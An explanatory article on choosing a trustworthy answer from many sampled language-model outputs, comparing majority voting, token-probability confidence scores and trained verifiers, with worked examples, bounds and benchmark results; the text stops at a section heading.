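# Choosing trustworthy AI answers by model confidence, majority voting or trained verifiers

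## The problem of choosing one answer from many

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software around it picks one partly at random. So the same model, given the same mathematics question ten times, will usually write ten different solutions, which may end in several different answers. This variation can be useful, because a model that solves a hard problem on one attempt in five will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time. But a user wants one answer, so some method has to choose it from the ten and estimate how far the user can rely on it.

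Three signals can guide the choice among a model's answers: the model's own confidence, agreement among the answers, and the scores of a separately trained verifier. Researchers have mostly tested these signals on problems with a known answer. It is harder to determine which signal's reliability drops least on problems that people can't check.

A *candidate*, or trace, is one sampled response with its written reasoning and final answer. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single candidate is correct. *Pass@N*, or coverage, is the chance that at least one of N candidates is correct. If pass@1 for a problem is p and the draws are independent, pass@N is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

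Putting a benchmark's average p into that formula always overestimates coverage when problems differ in difficulty, as Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts*. Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The average is 50%, so the formula gives 97% coverage with five candidates, but the true figure is about 70%. Researchers instead generate n candidates for each problem, count the c correct ones, compute 1 − C(n − c, N)/C(n, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and average the results.

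A *selector* is any rule that picks one answer from a set of candidates. The *oracle selector* is a hypothetical selector that picks a correct candidate whenever the set contains one. Its accuracy is pass@N by definition, and no other selector can beat it on the same candidates.

*Majority voting*, or self-consistency, returns the most common final answer among the candidates, even if fewer than half of them give it. It requires only the final answers and a way to tell when two of them are the same.

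*Trace confidence* is a score computed from the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens while writing a candidate. Using this score to choose an answer assumes that the model puts most of the probability on one token at each step in sound solutions and spreads it over many tokens in unsound ones.

A *trained verifier* is a model trained on examples of good and bad solutions. It takes a question and a candidate solution and outputs a score. An outcome reward model scores the whole solution, and a process reward model scores each step.

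Either kind of score can be used for *best-of-N* selection, which returns the highest-scoring candidate, or for *weighted voting*, which counts each candidate's vote in proportion to its score.

### Ten candidates, four of them right

Suppose a model is asked how many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. There are 999 positive whole numbers below 1,000. Subtracting the 499 even numbers and the 199 multiples of 5 removes the 99 multiples of 10 twice, so adding those back once gives the correct answer, 400. In this made-up example, the model writes ten candidate solutions. Four give 400, three give 301 because they don't add back the multiples of 10, and the other three give 399, 401 and 599.

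| Final answer | Candidates | Trace confidence | Verifier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (correct) | 4 | 0.58 to 0.71 | 0.70 to 0.92 |
| 301 | 3 | 0.78 to 0.83 | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| 399, 401, 599 | 1 each | 0.49 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.64 |

If four of ten candidate answers are correct, a random pick is right 40% of the time. A random set of two candidates includes a correct one 67% of the time, and a random set of five includes one 98% of the time.

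Majority voting uses only the first two columns and returns 400, with four votes out of ten. Two more draws ending in 301 would change the result. Best-of-N by trace confidence returns 301. Every line in the three candidates with that answer is fluent and every subtraction is right, so nothing forces the token probabilities down where a step is missing. Weighted voting narrowly returns 400 if the four confidences for 400 add up to 2.57 and the three for 301 add up to 2.41. The verifier's input includes the question and the whole solution, so its score can reflect the missing step, as it does in this table. The 301s are a *shared error*, a wrong answer that several samples reach, which is the main hazard for voting.

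### Coverage outruns selection

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 candidate answers per problem and found that coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, kept growing over that range. On most tasks, coverage was well fitted by a curve of the form exp(a·k^b), where k is the number of samples and a and b are fitted constants. The small model Gemma-2B's coverage of a set of competitive programming problems rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

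The 56% is coverage. An issue counts as solved if any of the 250 attempts passes the benchmark's tests, so the tests serve as the selector. Brown and colleagues had no such tests for mathematics word problems, and tried majority voting, best-of-N with a reward model, and voting weighted by the reward model's scores. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of the three selectors was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Taking a hundred times as many samples therefore raised coverage by 15.5 points, but raised the accuracy of the answer a user would see by at most 0.9 points. (The selectors level off after several hundred samples according to the paper's abstract, but at around 100 according to its body.) Voting can be expected to level off, since a correct answer that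 appears once in a thousand samples doesn't change which answer is most common.

Some of the ceiling is luck, probably more of it at the largest sample counts and where answers are short numbers, but there was also plenty of correct reasoning for a better selector to find. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) points out that Pass@N credits a lucky guess as fully as sound reasoning, and 10,000 tries leave room for lucky guesses. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) suspected that coverage grows partly because benchmark answers cluster on a few common values, and found that listing frequent answers beat repeated sampling for some models. However, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that had reached the right answer to grade-school problems, and judged over 90% of them logically valid. Even on problems that the model rarely solved, 11 of 15 solutions were valid,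 and three of the other four belonged to a problem whose official answer was wrong.

Newer work still finds a gap between coverage and voting, including in stronger models. Bay and Yearick reanalyzed the 2024 logs and found that on grade-school problems the 8-billion-parameter model reached coverage of 1.00 while voting levelled off at 0.87. In a separate log from a 1-billion-parameter model on 500 MATH problems, coverage reached 0.88 and voting 0.45, with little change after 64 samples. Best-of-N also flattens early. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) found that across 185 sets of scored answers, the median accuracy curve was within about three points of its best by the tenth candidate. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found that on harder geometry problems, the gap between coverage and a weighted vote grew from 22.45 points at 8 samples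 to 30.94 at 16.

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) report figures for current frontier models in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*. On Terminal-Bench 4, a test of agents working at a command line, making five attempts instead of one raises coverage by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Fable 5.1. They also had models score their own candidates repeatedly, and asked why more scoring doesn't close the gap to coverage. Let q be the chance that the scoring puts a particular wrong candidate above a particular right one. Then q = q² + q(1 − q), where the first term is squared bias and the second is variance. Averaging repeated scores shrinks the variance, as the order of each pair settles. But some pairs settle in the wrong order, and further repeats don't correct them. With two smaller open models, their best method levelled off an average of 14.3 points below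 pass@128, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro it levelled off about 9 points below pass@8.

Bay and Yearick's conclusion that the bottleneck is recognizing a right answer, not generating one, is too strong as a general rule. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave 150 recent competition problems to three open reasoning models, with 16 samples each. Voting was right 78.4% of the time, and a correct answer was among the samples 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was present in only 43% of cases. Even the oracle selector would leave more than half of those errors uncorrected, and fixing them requires better candidates or many more of them.

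The gap can be narrowed. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined many imperfect verifiers and raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B's selected answers to 87.7%, about the level of o3-mini, which was much more expensive to train.

Comparing results like these requires a common measure. The *share of the gap closed* is a selector's gain over a baseline, divided by the oracle selector's gain over the same baseline. The baseline is pass@1 unless otherwise stated. *GRACE* (2026), which describes a system that answers questions about data tables, shows why the choice of measure matters. A random pick among its candidates was right 62.9% of the time, majority voting 63.1%, the system's own selector 66.9% and the oracle 77.6%. The paper describes its selector as 86% of the way to the ceiling (66.9 divided by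 77.6), but a random pick is already 81% of the way by that measure. The selector closed 27% of the gap (4.0 points out of 14.7), and majority voting closed about 1%.

### Picking an answer and trusting it

Picking an answer only requires comparing candidates for the same question, so a method can pick the best of ten candidates even when all ten are bad. Trusting that answer also requires judging whether it is good enough to act on. In the example above, voting picks the correct answer, but with 40% support, it would be risky to stake money on it.

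Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, study trusting on its own, with one candidate per question and nothing to pick. Their scoring rule has a threshold τ. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and declining to answer earns zero. If the answer is correct with probability p, releasing it earns p − τ on average, so a system should release it only when p is above τ. At τ = 0.85 a mistake costs almost six times what a correct answer earns. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a trained scorer released 30.9% of answers where the model's own calibrated confidence had released 20.2%, and the error rate among released answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions the same scorer did worse than a system that never answers. (The literature on abstaining uses "coverage" for the share of questions answered,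 which has nothing to do with pass@N.)

The rule requires p to be a probability with good *calibration*, meaning that among answers with a stated or implied confidence of 0.8, about 80% should be correct. *Discrimination* is how well a score ranks correct candidates above incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with 0.5 for chance. Neither property implies the other. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a system that gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated but can't rank the answers. Conversely, dividing a set of well-calibrated scores by ten preserves their ranking but destroys their calibration.

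Good discrimination doesn't guarantee a correct pick either. Suppose the verifier in the example ranks every candidate correctly except the wrong one ending in 399, which it scores highest. It still orders 20 of the 24 pairs of one right and one wrong candidate correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83, but best-of-N returns 399.

Published AUROC figures often pool candidates from many questions, which can hide whether a score helps to choose among answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives a case with two questions and ten responses to each, where AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty responses but 0.5 within each question. This happens if nine responses are right on the easy question, one is right on the hard question, and the score is high for every response to the first and low for every response to the second. Such a score helps in deciding which answers to trust but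 not in picking among candidates. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) shows that pooled AUROC is a weighted average of a within-problem part and a between-problem part, and that the within-problem part has zero weight when there is one attempt per problem. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of samples that agree with the majority as a confidence score, and reports an AUROC of about 0.79 on mathematics with eight samples. This AUROC is computed across questions, so it is evidence about how well the score shows which answers to trust.

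### Degrees of checkability

How much the selection method matters depends on what else can check the answer. In the easiest case, there is an answer key or an executable test. Researchers can use a key to grade a selection method, but a user who already had the key wouldn't need the method. Users can run code tests on every candidate, but the tests are fallible. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code, and that for 35 of 122 competitive programming problems, the tests rejected solutions listed as correct.

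Accepting wrong programs is the more dangerous failure. Suppose a candidate is correct with probability p, correct candidates always pass, and wrong ones pass with probability f. Then the verifier's *precision*, the fraction of accepted answers that are correct, is p/(p + f(1 − p)). With p = 0.1 and f = 0.05, precision is 69%, regardless of the number of attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this argument against sampling until something passes in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They find that when wrong acceptances are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten. The value of f also depends on the model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models more often produce wrong outputs that pass fixed checks, and recommends measuring the error rate again whenever the model changes.

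Answers that experts can check only slowly, such as long proofs in ordinary prose, are harder to choose between. Brown and colleagues graded 105 solutions by hand from a pool of 1.28 million. Experts can audit a selector on a sample like that, but they can't replace it.

Some arguments are too long or intricate for people to check with confidence, and only a formal proof checker can do it. One such checker is Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its own formal language. For the proofs it can process, Lean is close to an oracle selector, and the number of candidates stops being a problem. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that Lean can't process every mathematical proof, and someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means the same thing as the original question.

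The last group is questions whose answers nobody can yet check. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) deals with research-level mathematics, where a correctness oracle is typically unavailable and reward models or language models acting as judges have to be used instead. It leaves out majority voting because voting requires every candidate to reduce to a discrete answer, such as a number or a yes. Nobody can compute pass@1, coverage, AUROC or the share of the gap closed on these questions, since all of them require knowing which candidates are correct. Evidence about how well the methods work, and training data for verifiers, must therefore come from easier problems. Researchers hope that a verifier trained on problems people can label will still work on harder ones, which they call *easy-to-hard generalization*.

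## Taking the most common answer

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced majority voting as a replacement for greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and so produces a single fixed answer. One of the paper's test questions describes a 60-mile bike trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

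Majority voting works when correct solutions reach the same answer and mistaken ones reach different answers. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) note in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* that there are many ways to answer a question incorrectly but very few ways to answer it correctly. With 40 samples per question, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 samples, which give most of the gain.

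The procedure has five steps:

1. Send the model the same question N times at a temperature above zero. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero every run would give essentially the same text. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model.
2. Extract the final answer from each response. This is easier if the prompt asks for a fixed format, such as a last line that begins "The answer is".
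3. Merge answers that mean the same thing.
4. Count one vote per response.
5. Return the answer with the most votes, and break ties by a rule that doesn't depend on which answer is right, such as a random draw.

Steps 2 and 3 cause most of the practical problems. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are always whole numbers from 0 to 999. But *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) describes logs in which the most common answer from the model Phi-4-reasoning was 60671 on one AIME problem and 487/3 on another. A simple check that the answer was a whole number in the allowed range would have rejected both.

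Equivalent answers written in different forms split the vote unless they are merged. Suppose the correct answer is 1/√3, and ten responses give 1/√3 three times, √3/3 twice, √3 four times and 1/2 once. Since 1/√3 and √3/3 are equal, the correct answer should win with five votes, but a program that compares answers as text returns √3, which has four. Lewkowycz and colleagues avoided this problem in their grading by comparing answers with SymPy, an algebra library that recognizes 1/√3 and √3/3 as equal. A numerical tolerance that is too loose can also add a wrong answer's votes to the correct one's.

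Free-form answers cannot be counted directly. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) points out that two voters choosing evenly among n possible answers agree with a probability of about 1/n. That is 25% for four answers and 1% for a hundred. Two essays or proofs will almost never match word for word, so every candidate gets one vote and none wins. Voting would then need a judge to decide which texts agree in substance, and the judge can be wrong. Programs are a partial exception, because software can run them and group them by their outputs.

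### What more samples reveal

Let p1 be the probability that a single sample gives the correct answer, and pk the probability that it gives a particular wrong answer k. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches its probability. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that the chance that the correct answer gets more votes than k then approaches 1 if p1 is larger than pk and 0 if p1 is smaller. A large vote therefore tends to select the model's most probable answer, even if that answer is wrong.

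Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, give a bound on how fast this happens. If p1 is larger than pk, the correct answer fails to beat rival k with probability at most

exp(−N(√p1 − √pk)²).

This bound follows from a standard argument. Each sample scores +1 if it gives the rival answer k, −1 if it gives the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and S is the total. The rival ties or wins only if S is at least zero. For any positive t, the probability of that is at most the average of exp(tS), which equals (1 − p1 − pk + p1·e^(−t) + pk·e^t)^N. The bracket is smallest when e^t = √(p1/pk), where it equals 1 − (√p1 − √pk)². Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), the probability is at most exp(−N(√p1 − √pk)²). The chance that the vote goes wrong is at most the sum of these bounds over all rivals.

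Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.40 and its nearest rival 0.20. With 128 samples, the upper bound on the risk is about 1.2%. If the rival has probability 0.35 instead, the bound is still about 43% with 512 samples, and lowering it to 1.2% takes about 2,600. The true risks are lower than these bounds. A normal approximation gives about 0.15% in the first case and 10% in the second with 512 samples. But the number of samples needed still grows very quickly as the gap between the two probabilities narrows.

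Now suppose the correct answer has probability 0.30, one wrong answer has 0.35, and the remaining 0.35 is spread thinly over many others. The same formula now puts an upper limit on the chance that voting succeeds, and with enough samples voting fails almost every time.

| Samples | Chance that the vote is right | Chance that at least one sample is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | about 42% | 97% |
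| 100 | about 27% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | about 2.5% | nearly 100% |

Voting over a few samples helps at first because it eliminates the scattered answers, while the correct answer can still beat, by chance, a wrong answer that the model gives more often. Each further increase in N makes that wrong answer more likely to win.

On hard questions, taking the most common answer often lowers the chance of being correct. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) took 64 samples per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The most common answer was less likely to be correct than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

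Both results can hold because the possible losses are smaller than the possible gains. A correct answer that trails a wrong one has less than half of the probability, so voting can lower the score on a question by at most 50 points. If the correct answer leads with just over a quarter of the probability, voting can raise the score by almost 75 points. The largest losses Bahuguna found were 47 and 46 points, and the largest gains were 66 and 70. Voting can therefore raise the average score over many questions, but on a single hard question it is more likely to hurt than help, at least with models this weak.

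### Stopping when the leader is clear

A fixed number of samples is wasteful on easy questions, where the first few answers agree. Komiyama and colleagues instead decide after each answer whether to ask for another. Their algorithm draws 1,000 random sets of answer probabilities that fit the counts so far, reserving a small weight for answers that haven't appeared yet. P is the share of these sets in which the most common answer so far has the highest probability, and it estimates the chance that this answer is the model's most probable one. The algorithm then computes s·P/(1 − P), where s is the number of distinct answers so far, and stops when the result passes a chosen threshold or after a maximum number of samples.

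With the open model GPT-OSS-20B on MATH500, a subset of MATH, an average of 3 samples per problem matched the accuracy of always taking 10, and an average of about 10 matched that of always taking 100. Computation fell by less, a factor of roughly two to five, because sampling tends to stop early on problems with short solutions.

The "best-of-∞" of the paper's title is the accuracy that voting would reach with unlimited samples. Komiyama and colleagues estimated it for eleven open models of up to 32 billion parameters, using at least 80 samples per problem. They tested all eleven on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and some of them on GPQA Diamond and MATH500. These are the results for three of the models, as percentages, with single-sample accuracy first and the limit second:

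| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.0 → 90.0 | 74.4 → 90.0 | 64.2 → 72.2 | 92.8 → 96.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.9 → 86.7 | 64.3 → 83.3 | 65.8 → 72.7 | 87.8 → 94.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 90.5 → 93.3 | 85.8 → 90.0 | 72.0 → 73.2 | 95.4 → 96.0 |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Even so, voting clearly helps all three models, and more samples wouldn't fix the errors that remain. GPT-OSS-20B's logs for the 2025 AIME show how much the result depends on whether the wrong answers agree with each other. On problem 13, only 17 of 85 samples were right, but the wrong answers were so scattered that the correct answer still won the vote. On problem 30, 14 of 85 were right, but more samples gave the wrong answer 188 than the correct answer 240.

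Stopping rules don't always reduce token use. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens two older rules needed to close 99% of the gap between single-sample accuracy and the accuracy at which plain voting levels off. Adaptive Consistency, which uses a Bayesian estimate of whether the leading answer is really ahead, needed 0.29 times as many tokens as plain voting with GPT-OSS-120B on a set of olympiad-style science questions. But in 2 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, it never reached the 99% target. The other rule waits for a block of samples that all agree, which can take very long when wrong answers are diverse.

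### Certificates of the most probable answer

Some methods go further and guarantee a limit on the risk of stopping with the wrong leader. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, estimate the number of samples needed as

N ≈ 2(a + b)/(a − b)² × ln(1/ε),

where a and b are the probabilities of the model's two most probable answers and ε is the accepted risk. At a 5% risk, separating 0.40 from 0.20 takes about 90 samples, and separating 0.40 from 0.35 takes about 1,800. In the earlier case, with a wrong answer at 0.35 and the correct one at 0.30, about 1,560 samples would be enough to establish that the wrong answer leads.

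Their stopping rule also requires the leading answer to be ahead of all the answers below second place combined. An answer with 30% of the probability can't meet this requirement if those lower-ranked answers add up to 40%. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) replaces the requirement with one that a leading answer can meet however many low-probability answers there are.

The user of CITE names a target answer before the test begins, for instance the leader in an earlier batch, and then draws fresh samples. The first part of the test works like a series of bets. A stake starts at 1, and each vote for the target multiplies it by 1 + λ, while each vote for the runner-up multiplies it by 1 − λ, with λ between 0 and 1. If the target is no more probable than a given rival, bets against that rival don't grow on average, and the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 3/ε is at most ε/3. At a 5%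 risk, the stake has to reach 60. With λ = 0.4, twenty votes for the target and four for the runner-up bring it to about 108. (The actual test averages over several values of λ.)

The second part deals with answers that haven't appeared yet, since one of them might be more probable than the target. An unseen answer could still have a probability of up to about 18% after 30 samples and about 7% after 100. CITE certifies the target only when a lower limit on its probability is above this upper limit for unseen answers. The whole guarantee is "anytime-valid", meaning it holds even if the user checks the count after every sample and stops as soon as the conditions are met. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because each extra check is another chance of a false alarm.

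Ota and colleagues state that this guarantee is distinct from correctness. The distinction is important in emergency-room triage, the use they suggest. There, a certificate would limit the risk of misidentifying the urgency score that the model gives most often, but not the risk that this score is wrong for the patient. If a model makes the same mistake in most of its samples, the method quickly produces a valid certificate for that mistake.

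### What a 90% vote is worth

The agreement rate, or the share of samples that match the winning answer, is an uncertain measure of how much to trust that answer, partly because of sampling error. If nine out of ten samples agree, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. With ninety out of a hundred, the range narrows to between 82% and 95%.

How often a large majority vote is right depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the model gives at least 90% of its votes to the correct answer on 57 of 100 questions and to a wrong answer on 3. A majority that large is then right 95% of the time (57 of 60). In a harder set the counts might be 12 and 10, and the same majority would be right only 55% of the time. Drawing more samples can't reveal this rate, so the user has to measure it on similar questions with known answers.

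How well agreement predicts accuracy varies by model and benchmark. Wang and colleagues found that the two were highly correlated on GSM8K. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used agreement among eight samples from two Qwen3 models to separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 on MATH-500 and 0.81 to 0.89 on four other benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, however, Bahuguna found that the answers with the highest agreement were right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B did better on its low-agreement questions. Larger models can have the same problem. Althoubi cites a 2026 audit by Kaihua Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where its agreement was above 80%. That figure is rough because the audit used runs submitted by students, with no record of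 the exact model version.

The answer format explains part of the difference. Two random guesses match a quarter of the time on a four-option question and about once in a thousand on the AIME. When many samples agree on a number like 588, chance is an implausible explanation, so either the reasoning is sound or the samples share a mistake. With four options, guessing also adds noise that no measure of agreement can remove. Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of GPQA Diamond. If it solved some questions and picked at random on the rest, it solved about 18%, and over half of its correct answers were luck. Althoubi calculates that this limits the AUROC of any confidence signal for that model to 0.735. The measured AUROC for agreement was 0.605.

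Reasoning at length can make a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, measuring the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to a problem are identical. (In the earlier example with ten candidates, three of the six wrong answers were 301 and the others all differed, so this probability is 3×2/(6×5) = 0.2.) For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, turning reasoning on raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.49, and it rose in all ten comparisons across two model sizes and five benchmarks. The average share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right also fell, from 37% to 14%. So a reasoning model's vote is right more often, but when it is wrong, the user sees less disagreement that could signal the error.

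Agreement between runs can be more useful for deciding when to answer than for choosing the answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks with several steps, running each task three times. Majority voting raised accuracy by at most 2 points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left 38% to 46% of the tasks unanswered. Agents were consistently wrong on 5.5% to 10% of tasks, and no filter based on agreement can catch those errors. These consistent errors made up 61% of the Claude model's errors, but only 25% of Llama's.

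On multiple-choice questions, the user can expose a consistent mistake by shuffling the options and asking again. In Ding's audit, as Althoubi reports it, shuffling lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement had depended on an option's position rather than its content.

Another check is to cut each solution off partway and have the model write the rest again. Iwase and colleagues cut at three quarters of the length. With GPT-OSS-120B on the science questions, the model reached the same answer again 66% of the time when the original was correct and 22% when it was wrong. An answer that wins the vote but often changes after the cut is therefore suspect. For a weaker model, the rates were much closer, at 45% and 38%. These rates are averages over problems where the samples included at least one right and one wrong answer, so they are no evidence about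 unanimous mistakes.

Majority voting may fail on Problem 15 of the 2025 AIME even when a user compares the votes of two models. The correct answer is 735, but in the logs of Komiyama and colleagues, none of 160 samples from Phi-4-reasoning and none of 85 from GPT-OSS-20B gave it. The most common answer from both models was 147, so a user who compared the two votes would have taken the second as confirmation of the first.

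## Ranking and filtering answers by the model's own confidence

Trace confidence could identify some right answers that lose a majority vote. If GPT-OSS-20B's 14 right samples on Problem 30 of the 2025 AIME had higher confidence than the rest, a selector could have picked them out. Confidence can't help on Problem 15, where none of the samples was right. Calculating the score takes almost no extra compute, because the model computes the token probabilities anyway.

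### Scoring a single token

At position i of a trace, the model gives a probability Pᵢ(j) to each token j in its vocabulary of V tokens. Four scores each turn these probabilities into a number. In the table, yᵢ is the token the software picked, and the logarithms are natural.

| Score | Value at position i | More confident when |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | log Pᵢ(yᵢ) | higher |
| Entropy | −Σ Pᵢ(j) log Pᵢ(j), over all V tokens | lower |
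| Self-certainty | −(1/V) Σ log(V·Pᵢ(j)), over all V tokens | higher |
| DeepConf's token confidence | −(1/k) Σ log Pᵢ(j), over the k most probable tokens | higher |

The mean log-probability, (1/n) Σ log Pᵢ(yᵢ), is the average of the first score over the n tokens of a trace. Perplexity, a common measure of language models, is the exponential of its negative, so it gives the same ranking of traces. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) introduced the third score, which measures how far the probabilities are from being all equal. The fourth comes from *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the DeepConf method.

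The minus sign in the last formula looks like a mistake, since it makes improbable tokens raise the score. But probabilities add up to 1. If the top token has almost all of the probability, the other tokens on the list have very little, and their logarithms are large negative numbers. A vocabulary of only four tokens is enough to show this, with k = 4:

| | One token at 0.97, three at 0.01 | All four at 0.25 |
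|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the top token | −0.03 | −1.39 |
| Entropy | 0.17 | 1.39 |
| Self-certainty | 2.08 | 0 |
| Token confidence | 3.46 | 1.39 |

Token confidence equals self-certainty plus log V here because k covers the whole vocabulary. Real vocabularies are far larger, and *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026) sets k to 20. Nineteen of the twenty terms are then for tokens other than the most probable one, so the score mostly reflects how improbable the alternatives are. At a token confidence of 15, the geometric mean of the twenty probabilities is about 3 in 10 million.

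Only the log-probability depends on which token the software picked. If it picked one of the 1% tokens in the example, the log-probability would fall to −4.61, and the other three scores wouldn't change. Kang and colleagues found that this difference matters in practice when they drew 64 samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harder MATH problems. Correct responses had higher self-certainty on average than incorrect ones. Perplexity separated the two groups less clearly and favored responses that contained no answer.

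### Scoring a whole trace

The simplest score for a trace is the average confidence of its tokens. Kang and colleagues explain that this average can reveal a single mistake because an error in an early step also lowers confidence in the steps that follow. In their example, one sample factors a quadratic equation incorrectly and then makes no further errors in its calculations. Its self-certainty during those calculations stays lower than that of a sample that was correct from the start.

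Fu and colleagues object that an average over a whole trace can hide a short breakdown. Suppose one trace of 20,000 tokens has a token confidence of 14 except for a stretch of 2,000 tokens at 8, and another trace has a steady 13. The first trace ranks higher, with an average of 13.4, despite the breakdown. DeepConf therefore averages token confidence within a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and can use the lowest window average as the trace's score, which is about 8 for the first trace and 13 for the second. A less extreme version averages the lowest 10% of the windows.

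DeepConf's other main option is tail confidence, the average confidence over the last 2,048 tokens of a trace. Both groups found the end of a trace more informative than the beginning. When Fu and colleagues kept only the traces with the highest confidence in their first 10% of tokens, average accuracy was lower than with plain voting. They attribute this to the opening of a typical trace, which mostly restates the problem and tries out plans. Liu and colleagues scored windows of 64 tokens and found that later windows generally separated right traces from wrong ones better.

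### From scores to an answer

Best-of-N by confidence works on essays and other free-form answers, but one wrong trace with an unusually high score is enough to make it pick a wrong answer. Kang and colleagues found that, on mathematics problems with clear final answers, best-of-N by self-certainty was less accurate than majority voting with the same number of samples.

Several rules combine confidence with voting. Weighted voting can weight each trace's vote by its confidence. Filtering keeps only the most confident traces, such as the top 10% or 90%, and then takes a weighted vote. Kang and colleagues proposed Borda voting, which ranks the N traces by confidence and gives the trace at rank r a vote of (N − r + 1)^p. At p = 0 this is majority voting, and as p grows it approaches best-of-N.

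Suppose six of ten traces share a wrong answer and have a confidence of 10.5, and the other four have the right answer and a confidence of 15.

| Rule | Total for the wrong answer | Total for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 6 | 4 |
| Weighted voting | 63 | 60 |
| Borda voting, p = 1 | 21 | 34 |
| Top 30%, then weighted voting | 0 | 45 |

Weighted voting picks the wrong answer here even though every right trace is more confident than every wrong one. With two answers, it overturns a majority only if the ratio of average confidences is larger than the ratio of votes. Here the confidence ratio is 15/10.5, or 1.43, and the vote ratio is 6/4, or 1.5. The result also depends on the scale's zero point. Subtracting 10 from every score leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the totals 3 for the wrong answer and 20 for the right one, so the right answer wins. Since self-certainty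 and token confidence can differ by little more than a constant, the result of a weighted vote can depend on an arbitrary choice of formula. Borda voting and filtering mostly avoid this problem because they rely on the ranking.

If instead the six traces at 10.5 are right and the four at 15 are wrong, majority voting and weighted voting both return the right answer. Borda voting with p = 1 and the top-30% filter both return the wrong one. A hard filter helps only if the traces it keeps are right more often than those it discards, and on a new question the user can't tell whether they are.

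### One good model and several mixed ones

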